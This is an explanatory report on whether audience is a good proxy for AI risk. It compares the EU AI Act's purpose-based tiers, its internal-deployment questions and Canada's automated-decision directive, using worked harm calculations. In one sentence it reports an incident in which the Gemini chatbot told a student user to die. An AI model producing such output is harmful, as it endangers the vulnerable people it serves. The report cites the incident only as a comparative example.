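# Is audience a good proxy for AI risk? Public exposure, internal use and tiered rules

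## What does it mean to scale scrutiny by audience?

Scaling scrutiny by audience means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system more or less closely depending on its audience, the people who use it directly. These may be the public, an organisation's staff, or only the system's developers. A chatbot that a bank offers to its customers may face more checks than a program that only the bank's analysts use, and a program that a laboratory is still testing may face hardly any. Some rules instead scale scrutiny by decision effect, which is how far a system's output settles a matter of rights, benefits, safety or liberty. The European Union's AI Act, government directives and AI developers' own frameworks use one or both of these features.

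Rule-makers care about audience and decision effect mainly as proxies for risk, meaning easily observed features that stand in for one that is hard to measure. A system that makes decisions about citizens often isn't public, though the two features are easy to confuse. A program that selects tax returns for investigation may have an audience of a few officers and a strong decision effect on thousands of taxpayers. A museum's chatbot for opening hours has a large audience and no decision effect.

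### Why regulators use tiers

A tier is a class of systems that a rule subjects to the same level of scrutiny. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) used the word for regulations that impose lighter requirements on smaller firms than on larger ones. Its model includes administrative costs for the firm and for the agency that oversees it, and AI regulation has both.

Agencies have few reviewers. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), evaluate the models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for using those powers had 36 people. Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times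 report that the Office's AI safety unit had about 40 people and that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. A few dozen people cannot examine everything, so someone has to decide what they examine first.

The other cost falls on providers, including those whose systems do no harm. Working out how likely a system is to hurt someone can mean going through billions of user logs, running simulations and tracing effects far downstream, an expense that small and medium-sized companies struggle to absorb (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* says of regulation in general that identical requirements burden small firms more relative to their size, and that tiered rules can raise the net benefit to society. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) describes risk-based regulation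 as a way to target the highest-risk activities and so lower the burden on the rest. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) says the purpose of the EU's tiers is to keep the burden proportionate to the risk.

A regulator that uses tiers must decide which systems belong in each one, and risk itself is a poor basis for sorting them. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Even with an agreed definition, measuring every system's risk before assigning it to a tier would take the effort that tiers are meant to save.

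Criteria that are easy to observe are therefore appealing. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) gives the example of legislators who want only responsible people to drive and so set a minimum age of sixteen. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) cites a Federal Aviation Administration rule that required pilots to retire at 60. An official can read a birth date in seconds, but judging a person's sense of responsibility or fitness to fly takes much longer. Audience appeals for the same reason, since anyone with a browser can usually tell whether a company offers a chatbot to the public.

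### Users and affected people

The affected people are everyone whose lives are changed by a system's outputs or actions, whether or not they use it. In a hospital example from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a system recommends a 30 mg dose of penicillin, and a doctor reads the recommendation and prescribes 50 mg. The doctor is the user, but the prescription affects the patient, who may never learn that the system exists. A count of the audience leaves the patient out.

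The people affected by an AI system are sometimes its users, but not always. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares two incidents from November 2024 that involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, the Gemini chatbot told its user, a student, to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%, which harmed the outlets whether or not they used Google's search themselves.

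How often AI harms people other than its users is less settled. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents by hand and found that most harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. They note that Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 639 incidents across AI of all kinds, where the vast majority harmed the person directly using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. That is plausible, but the methods also differed, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

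The data from Li and colleagues still give some reason to consider audience. The most common failure they recorded was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. A tool that anyone can open will attract more people with bad intentions than one that only 30 clerks can open, so a large audience can be a warning sign even where the users themselves come to no harm. The data probably understate the harm from internal systems, because staff may conceal unsanctioned use of AI at work and companies have little reason to publish faults they find during development.

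### Expected harm

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. The simplest way to combine them, according to Gasiola and colleagues, is expected risk: multiply the probability of each possible harmful event by its severity, then add up the products. If every affected person faces the same chance of the same harm, the sum reduces to

expected harm = affected people × chance of harm per person × severity

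Audience measures only the number of users, which is not one of the formula's three factors. It can stand in for the first factor, the number of people affected, when users and affected people are roughly the same group, but it gives no direct information about the other two.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A public chatbot has 200,000 users and misleads 1% of them, at a cost of €20 each. At a government agency, 30 officers read fraud scores that a program has computed for 500,000 people. The program wrongly flags 1% of those people, costing each of them €3,000 in stopped payments and legal help.

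| | Public chatbot | Fraud score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 200,000 | 30 |
| Affected people | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of harm per person | 1% | 1% |
| Severity | €20 | €3,000 |
| Expected harm | €40,000 | €15 million |

The fraud score does 375 times as much expected harm as the chatbot, with a tiny fraction of the users. Most of the gap comes from severity, which is 150 times higher, while the number of people affected is only 2.5 times higher. A regulator who looked at decision effect would have had a good chance of noticing the fraud score, since errors in an output that can stop someone's benefits tend to do serious harm. Going by audience, the regulator would have looked at the chatbot first. Audience does become informative at a large enough scale. With 75 million users, the chatbot would do as much expected harm as the fraud score, and the largest chatbots have more users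 than that.

The formula also has weaknesses. It measures harm in euros for convenience, but the European Commission has said it could not put a monetary value on the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues think harms can still be ranked by severity, and point out that courts already do something similar when they weigh one right against another.

A second weakness is that expected harm, being an average, can make a very unlikely catastrophe look like a minor nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour starting with severity and estimating probability only for systems whose possible harms are grave enough. The average works well for a fraud score that makes thousands of similar errors a year. But there is no record of past events from which to estimate the probability that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, so any figure would be largely a guess.

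The chance of harm also depends on what counts as an event. A provider could truthfully report that a single conversation with its chatbot almost never hurts anyone, while small harms from millions of conversations add up over a year. Multiplying the chance by the number of affected people partly corrects for this, if the chance is measured per person over a fixed period rather than per conversation.

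### Two kinds of error

Any proxy will misplace some systems. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does cover. Schauer's example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs. Similarly, a rule that puts all public systems in the top tier and all internal ones in the bottom tier would subject the museum chatbot to too much scrutiny and the fraud score to too little.

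Moving the boundary usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) treats this as a choice of values about whether a regulator should lean towards protecting individuals and accept that some systems that are not high-risk will be classified as high-risk.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to correct later. Schauer observes that letting the guide dog in seems to take less authority than stretching the sign to cover bears, although he warns that this impression rests on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse. The asymmetry seems to hold for AI. An official can excuse a harmless chatbot from a duty, but needs some legal basis to impose one on an internal program that the rule left out. The chatbot's provider also knows about the needless paperwork and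 has good reason to object, whereas a person wrongly flagged by a fraud score may not know the score exists.

The number of errors can hide how serious they are. In another invented case, a regulator responsible for 100 systems wants every system with more than €10,000 of expected harm in the top tier, but sorts them by audience alone.

| Systems | Audience | Expected harm each | Expected harm in total | Tier by audience | Correct? |
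| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Public | €50,000 | €1 million | Top | Yes |
| 78 | Internal | €1,000 | €78,000 | Bottom | Yes |
| 2 | Internal | €15 million | €30 million | Bottom | No |

Audience sorts 98 of the 100 systems correctly, with no over-inclusion. Yet the top tier accounts for only €1 million of about €31.1 million in harm, or roughly 3%, and the two misplaced systems account for nearly all the rest. Picking 20 systems at random would do better on average, capturing 20% of the harm, although about two draws in three would miss both of the dangerous systems.

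The result depends entirely on those two systems. If each had carried €50,000 of harm, like the public ones, the same sorting with the same two mistakes would have put about 85% of the harm in the top tier. Whether audience is a good proxy therefore depends on how much harm comes from the few worst internal systems, a factual question that can't be answered with invented numbers.

### Three tests for a proxy

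The most important test of the proxy is whether it catches the large harms, and the results have to be measured in harm. A high share of correctly sorted systems is weak evidence on its own, and so is a long list of public systems that caused trouble, because neither measures how much harm the proxy missed.

Audience is generally easier to apply than decision effect. This matters because ACUS counts the resources people spend finding out whether and how a rule applies to them among the rule's costs. To assess decision effect, someone has to find out what officers actually do with a score, and two honest assessors might disagree. Audience also has unclear cases, such as a program that only staff operate but that drafts the letters an agency sends to the public.

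Thresholds change how firms behave, and they can be gamed. The Australian Treasury found that tiered rules can discourage small firms from growing, because they would lose their lighter treatment. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related tactic, "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whatever way of measuring risk suits it. For instance, a provider might collect very little data on harm, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero.

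A rule based on audience is even easier to get around. An agency could take a public chatbot off its website and have a clerk type in citizens' questions and read the answers back over the telephone. The chatbot would then be an internal tool, meaning that only the agency's own staff operate it. If the clerk never corrects an answer, the same citizens receive the same wrong advice, and the expected harm is unchanged.

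## How does the EU AI Act sort systems, and does it count who uses them?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. The size of a system's audience does not affect whether the Act bans it or classes it as high-risk. But audience matters for a lighter set of transparency duties and for which authority supervises a system. It also matters for general-purpose models, whose registered users the Act counts.

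Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A government agency that builds a program for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

### From banned practices to spam filters

The strictest tier covers the practices that Article 5 bans. Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a law firm's guide from October 2024, lists eight, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and crime predictions based solely on a person's profile. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

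None of these bans depends on how many people use the system, and some cover tools that only officials operate. Police may not identify people in real time by their faces or other biometric features in publicly accessible spaces, except in a few cases such as searches for abduction victims. "Publicly accessible" describes the place being monitored, such as a street or station, even though only a few officers use the system.

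Below the bans come high-risk systems, the class of permitted systems with the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risks over the system's whole life, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 6 gives two routes into this class. The product route covers goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which fall under the laws in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo assessment by an outside body. The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

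- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether one recruiter uses it or ten thousand do. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the program's purpose, so it doesn't by itself lower the program's tier. The guidelines won't be binding even once final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

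Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Officials can read those documents, so purpose is fairly easy to observe, but the provider writes them and therefore has some control over its own tier. The European Commission tries to limit that control. If a provider markets an assistant for every kind of task, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't keep it out of the high-risk class. A customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties.

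Whether Annex III covers a system sometimes depends on who uses it, but not on how many people do. Several entries, including those on law enforcement and benefits, cover systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that runs an AI system to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. If the police had delegated the work to the firm, it would have been acting on their behalf. The user's identity therefore adds scrutiny to officials' internal tools, whereas a lighter rule for staff-only systems would reduce it.

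Other entries depend on who is affected. A system that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while one that scores only companies is not. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, Article 7 of the AI Act requires it to take into account how widely organisations use such systems and how many people they could harm. The number of people can therefore influence which uses the Act treats as high-risk, but it does not affect how a particular system is classified.

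Article 50 is the closest the Act comes to a test of audience. Its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty is not limited to systems used by the public, so it also covers a chatbot for employees.

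Parts of Article 50 single out the public. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People need not be told that they are interacting with an AI system if the law authorises it for fighting crime, unless the public can use it to report offences. For emotion recognition, by contrast, the deployer must inform the people exposed to the system, who are often not its users. All these duties apply in addition to any that the Act imposes on high-risk systems.

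Everything else falls into the lowest tier, which according to Matheson probably holds most systems. The guide's example is an email spam filter. Organisations have almost no duties for such systems beyond supporting their staff's knowledge of AI. The Digital Omnibus weakened that duty, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

Some systems with an Annex III use have little influence on the decisions they feed into. Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk class if the system does at least one of the following:

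- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text or marking exact duplicates.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a report without changing the conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
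- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a case handler will need.

Many of these are enabling uses, in which the system prepares, sorts or informs work that someone else then decides on or carries out. The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. In its examples, a system can qualify if it organises information without evaluating it. A system may file visa documents into fixed folders for identity papers and travel plans, but it loses the exception if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" or suggests whether an applicant is credible. A school admissions system may sort applications by the grade applied for, as long as it doesn't evaluate the applicants.

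Whether a preparatory task qualifies for an exception depends largely on how close its output comes to the final decision. Giving a case handler general background can qualify, but making a recommendation on the individual case cannot, because the Commission regards it as decisive even where a person signs off. A provider also cannot split a scoring system into small modules and claim an exception for each. The draft guidelines treat modules, or AI agents that work together, as one high-risk system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

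An Annex III system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four exceptions. A system profiles people if it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. A customs program that assesses shipments from their routes and contents doesn't do this. A program that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies profiles recruiters if it also evaluates their personal characteristics, in which case the people affected include the organisation's own staff.

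The profiling rule is valuable because it leaves less room for argument. A provider might plausibly claim that a fraud score only prepares an official's decision, but it would struggle to deny that the score evaluates a person. Outside profiling, providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies. The European Commission says there is no separate test of whether the system actually poses a risk. A system that meets one of the conditions can leave the high-risk class even if some risk remains.

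### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the product route but did not change the uses in Annex III or the conditions in Article 6(3). A safety component is now one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts unless its failure would be dangerous. A product also falls outside the route if it needs outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference that doesn't affect either.

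The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. None of these changes depends on a system's audience.

Providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register their systems in an EU database. Under the Omnibus, they no longer have to give a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on, and authorities can request the full assessment. But people outside government can no longer read the provider's reasons in the database, which makes a wrong classification harder to spot, particularly for an internal tool that outsiders never see in operation.

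The dates changed most.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; 2 December 2026 for the new bans |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market |

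The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. High-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Although the Act sorts systems by purpose, the delay means it currently puts more scrutiny on systems that talk to people than on systems that help make decisions about them. A public chatbot has had to identify itself as AI since August 2026, but a program that helps decide who gets benefits has until at least December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements.

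The Omnibus also gave audience a role in supervision. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, a label EU law reserves for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The lawmakers cite these services' reach and potential for large harms to society. Being part of such a service changes which authority supervises a system, but not the system's tier.

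### When the Act starts to apply

An AI system comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying it for first use in the EU, to a deployer or "for own use". An agency that writes a fraud-scoring program and gives it to 30 of its officers has put it into service, even though it has sold nothing and no outsider can use the program.

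The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions depend on purpose and timing, not on the number of users, although systems under development tend to have few. A prototype with five users loses the Article 2(8) exemption once they start using it for real work.

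Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes also fall outside the Act, whoever makes or runs them. If an army and a police force use the same system, and the police use it for ordinary investigations, the Act applies. The exclusion exists largely because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. It is not evidence of low risk, since a targeting system can have as strong a decision effect as any software.

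### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which developers can build into many systems. Large language models are the main example. The Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

The AI Act's upper tier for general-purpose models covers those with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Providers can contest the presumption. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and a convenient one because a developer can calculate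 it before anyone has used the model.

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on capability tests, and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts, but has no set threshold.

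Here the Act does count users. One argument for this is that a fault in one model can spread through thousands of companies' products at once. But a model that its developer never releases has no registered customers, however dangerous its abilities. If the Act applied to such a model at all, only the compute presumption and the other technical criteria could put it in the upper tier.

Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph before a law's articles; courts may use it to interpret the law but not to override it.) However, the duties for models should not apply if the provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

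Under the recital, therefore, internal use alone doesn't exempt a model. A company whose model tidies the minutes of its meetings would probably qualify for the exemption. If the same model helped choose which employees to dismiss, the exemption would no longer apply, because their rights would be at stake.

### Does the Act cover models that developers keep in-house?

Developers of frontier models often use a model themselves for some time before releasing it, and may never release it. This is called internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) offers four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal deployment under the Act.

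On the plainest reading, the Act covers internal use because its definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU, and its definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal systems from external ones. A developer that gives a coding agent to staff in its Paris office would then come under the Act. It is unclear what "in the Union" requires when the servers and most of the staff are elsewhere.

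Pistillo's reading of "placing on the market" is less convincing. He borrows from the EU's deforestation regulation, where a commercial activity can include use in a trader's own business. He also notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But he concedes that the phrase doesn't naturally suggest a product that never leaves the company, and that reading it so broadly would remove most of the difference between it and "putting into service".

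The remaining readings concern deployers and outputs. The Act covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use a system under their authority, so a developer's EU operations could qualify by using the developer's own tools. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. On Pistillo's reading, if a developer runs a research agent in California and its engineers in Dublin work with the results, the Act could apply even though the agent never ran in Europe.

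Even if the Act covers an agent that helps train its developer's next model, the agent would probably fall in the minimal-risk tier with spam filters, because Annex III has no entry for AI research. Heavier duties would have to come from the rules on the general-purpose model inside the agent, where the text supports Pistillo less. The Act applies to *systems* that providers place on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose *models* only when providers place them on the market. Its definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

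Pistillo answers with Recital 97. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do useful work inside a company, so its developer will usually have built it into a system. Under the recital, the model counts as placed on the market once that system enters service. He adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover weaker in-house systems and miss the most capable ones.

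The argument is reasonable, but it gives little weight to the recital's exception for purely internal processes, which the memorandum quotes only in a footnote. A developer could argue that its research agent affects nobody's rights and that it could supply its products without the agent. The second claim becomes harder to defend as the agent builds more of the next product. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "essential".

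Another objection is that developers could describe most of what an in-house model does as research and claim the scientific research exemption. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the sole purpose of both building and using the system, and Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. He draws an analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. By that analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not an agent that makes the company's chips run more efficiently.

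Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scientific projects can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and research under the EU's data protection law is a broad category that includes privately funded work and technological development. The purpose of research can also change later, when a company uses a general finding in its next product.

He reads Article 2(8) more narrowly, as covering only work before any deployment, internal or external. That reading fits the text, but the Act doesn't specify how much of training and testing counts as such work. A developer might describe months of everyday use by its staff as testing, and an outside authority would find that hard to disprove.

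Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, a summary published with the memorandum in December 2025, called the whole matter an open question. The official texts of 2026 have not settled it. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but left the disputed provisions unchanged. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk. The final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions in-house use, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

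### A benefits score and a public chatbot

Suppose a benefits agency builds two systems. One gives its officers a fraud-risk score for each claimant. The other is a chatbot on the agency's website that explains how to apply and which documents to bring.

| Step | Benefits score | Public chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, through the agency's own use | Yes, through the agency's own use |
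| Is it a banned practice? | No, unless it amounts to social scoring | No |
| Is it an Annex III use? | Yes, evaluating eligibility for benefits | No |
| Does an Article 6(3) exception apply? | No, because it profiles people | Not needed |
| Must it identify itself as AI? | No, it doesn't converse with anyone | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| When do its main duties start? | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if already in service | 2 August 2026 |

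The score has a smaller audience than the other system but carries heavier duties. *Recital 58* of the Act explains that benefits are on the list because people who rely on them are typically in a vulnerable position towards the authorities, and a wrong decision can threaten their livelihood. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classes a very similar scoring system as high-risk. It also classes a system that only flags applications for an officer to investigate as high-risk, since a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The Act also requires the agency to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

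The chatbot stays in the transparency tier as long as it gives general information. The European Commission's closest example is a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services, which falls outside the benefits entry because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. A chatbot that gives an officer legal answers tailored to a claimant's case is high-risk, while one that only looks up facts such as the claimant's age can use the Article 6(3) exception. If the public chatbot began to assess whether a particular visitor qualified for a benefit, it could also become high-risk, even if its audience stayed the same.

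The telephone workaround described earlier would avoid Article 50. If a clerk read out the chatbot's answers, callers would lose their right to know that the advice came from AI. The workaround would not change the tier of a system that evaluates eligibility, because the system's purpose would stay the same.

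## How do governments decide which of their own AI systems to check?

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom all have rules for the AI systems that their own departments use. These rules are instructions to officials, so unlike the AI Act they place no direct duties on private companies. The department that wants to use a system does most of the classification itself. Canada and the United States classify systems mainly by the effects of the decisions they are used for, while the United Kingdom gives more weight to audience.

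### Canada's gap for public servants

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. It covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system can be covered whether it makes the decision or only helps an official make it, and even if it only follows a set of fixed rules.

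When the directive took effect in April 2019, it covered only decisions on services for clients outside the government, such as passports and Employment Insurance. Coverage depended on whom the decisions affected, so a program that only officers operated was covered if it helped decide passport applications, but not if it helped decide which officers to promote.

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies called the directive's exclusion of federal employees a key problem. They worked on data and AI policy at the Secretariat, which oversees the directive, but their report did not represent the government's official view. Canadian media had reported that the government was using automated systems to help diversify its senior ranks. The systems shortlisted candidates from behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies.

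Bitar and colleagues warned that hiring tools can learn bias from past decisions. Amazon found that an experimental system, trained on ten years of mostly male résumés, marked down qualifications associated with women. Having a person make the final choice might not solve the problem, because people tend to treat automated output as neutral.

There was also a legal argument for covering some internal systems. Decisions on recruitment, staffing and pay can be administrative decisions, just like decisions on benefits, so a directive meant to make such decisions fair had little reason to leave them out. Excluding them made the directive under-inclusive, in Schauer's terms. Bitar and colleagues still expected most services that one department runs for others, such as email or data centres, to stay out of scope, because they rarely involve decisions about individuals.

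The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services, including hiring, performance management and employee security screening. The changes took effect on 25 April 2023, and departments had another year to make existing systems comply. The scope clause now refers to decisions and related assessments "about a client", and the government defines clients to include people who receive internal services.

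The remaining gaps depend mostly on which institution runs a system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 institutions count as departments, but the law that created the Canada Revenue Agency excludes it. If that agency uses a program to select tax returns for investigation, the directive doesn't apply, even if the program strongly affects the decision. National security systems are also exempt, though the government asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

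### Two chatbots

The scope guide's examples include a chatbot that directs clients to government websites, which is out of scope, and one that recommends a course of action to officers, which is in scope. Sorting by audience would give the opposite result, since the public uses the first chatbot and only staff use the second.

The public chatbot must still meet the government's rules on privacy, security and information management. But its department doesn't have to assess its impact under the directive or publish anything about it. That is sensible if the worst outcome is that someone visits the wrong web page, but less so if people miss out on a benefit because they relied on the chatbot and never applied. The directive doesn't cover that case because there is no administrative decision.

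The Canadian test covers more systems that support a decision without making it than the AI Act does. It applies to a system that only presents an officer with information from several sources, whereas under the AI Act a provider may be able to claim an exception if the system organises information without evaluating it. The Canadian test also covers systems that summarise a client's details, estimate the probability of fraud or filter job applicants before interviews. It excludes clerical steps, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. It also excludes simple legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying them takes no judgment.

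The directive exempts research and experimentation to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring new technology. The exemption depends on whether the results affect real clients. It covers a model that runs on sample data in a laboratory, but not a small pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about even a few actual applicants.

### From answers to levels

Once a system is in scope, officials complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They then publish the final result. The questionnaire's current version, from October 2025, has 65 questions about risk.

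| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If a system earns at least 80% of those points, officials deduct 15% from its risk score. They then divide the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level.

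Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. With at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. The change matters because the duties differ by level. These are some of them, from the version of the directive that followed the 2023 amendments:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision by a person? | Approval to operate |
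| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | None | Not required | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Not required | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Required | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Required | Treasury Board |

The weights are surprising for a rule about decisions, because how a system handles data can add more points than all of its effects on people's rights, health and finances. A system with the worst possible answers in both the decision and impact areas would collect 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. The system would need about 26 more points from other areas to reach Level III, where a person has to make the final decision.

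The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has investigated less can therefore receive a lower level. This resembles "risk hacking", although it could easily happen without bad intent.

The score seems to depend little on how many people use a system or are affected by it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about what proportion of clients a system will apply to. If a system covers everyone in its program, the answer is 100% whether the program has 200 clients or 2 million. The number of people does come up in the advice that departments may want to update the assessment more often if a system affects many clients.

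### A scored example

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring worked for one internal tool. The department recalculates an Employment Insurance claim when it receives new information, such as from a former employer, which produces about 300,000 items of work a year. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on older claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can close the cases where the model predicts no change, while officers concentrate on the others.

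The model received 30 points. Data handling accounted for 18 of them, including four each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems. Another nine points came from the model's expected impact, two from the reasons for automation and one from the type of decision.

The department appears to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, just inside Level I. The model earned 29 of the 46 points then available for reducing risk, too few for the 15% deduction. Three more risk points would have put it in Level II, which would have required the department to get an expert review and publish a notice that it was automating part of the process.

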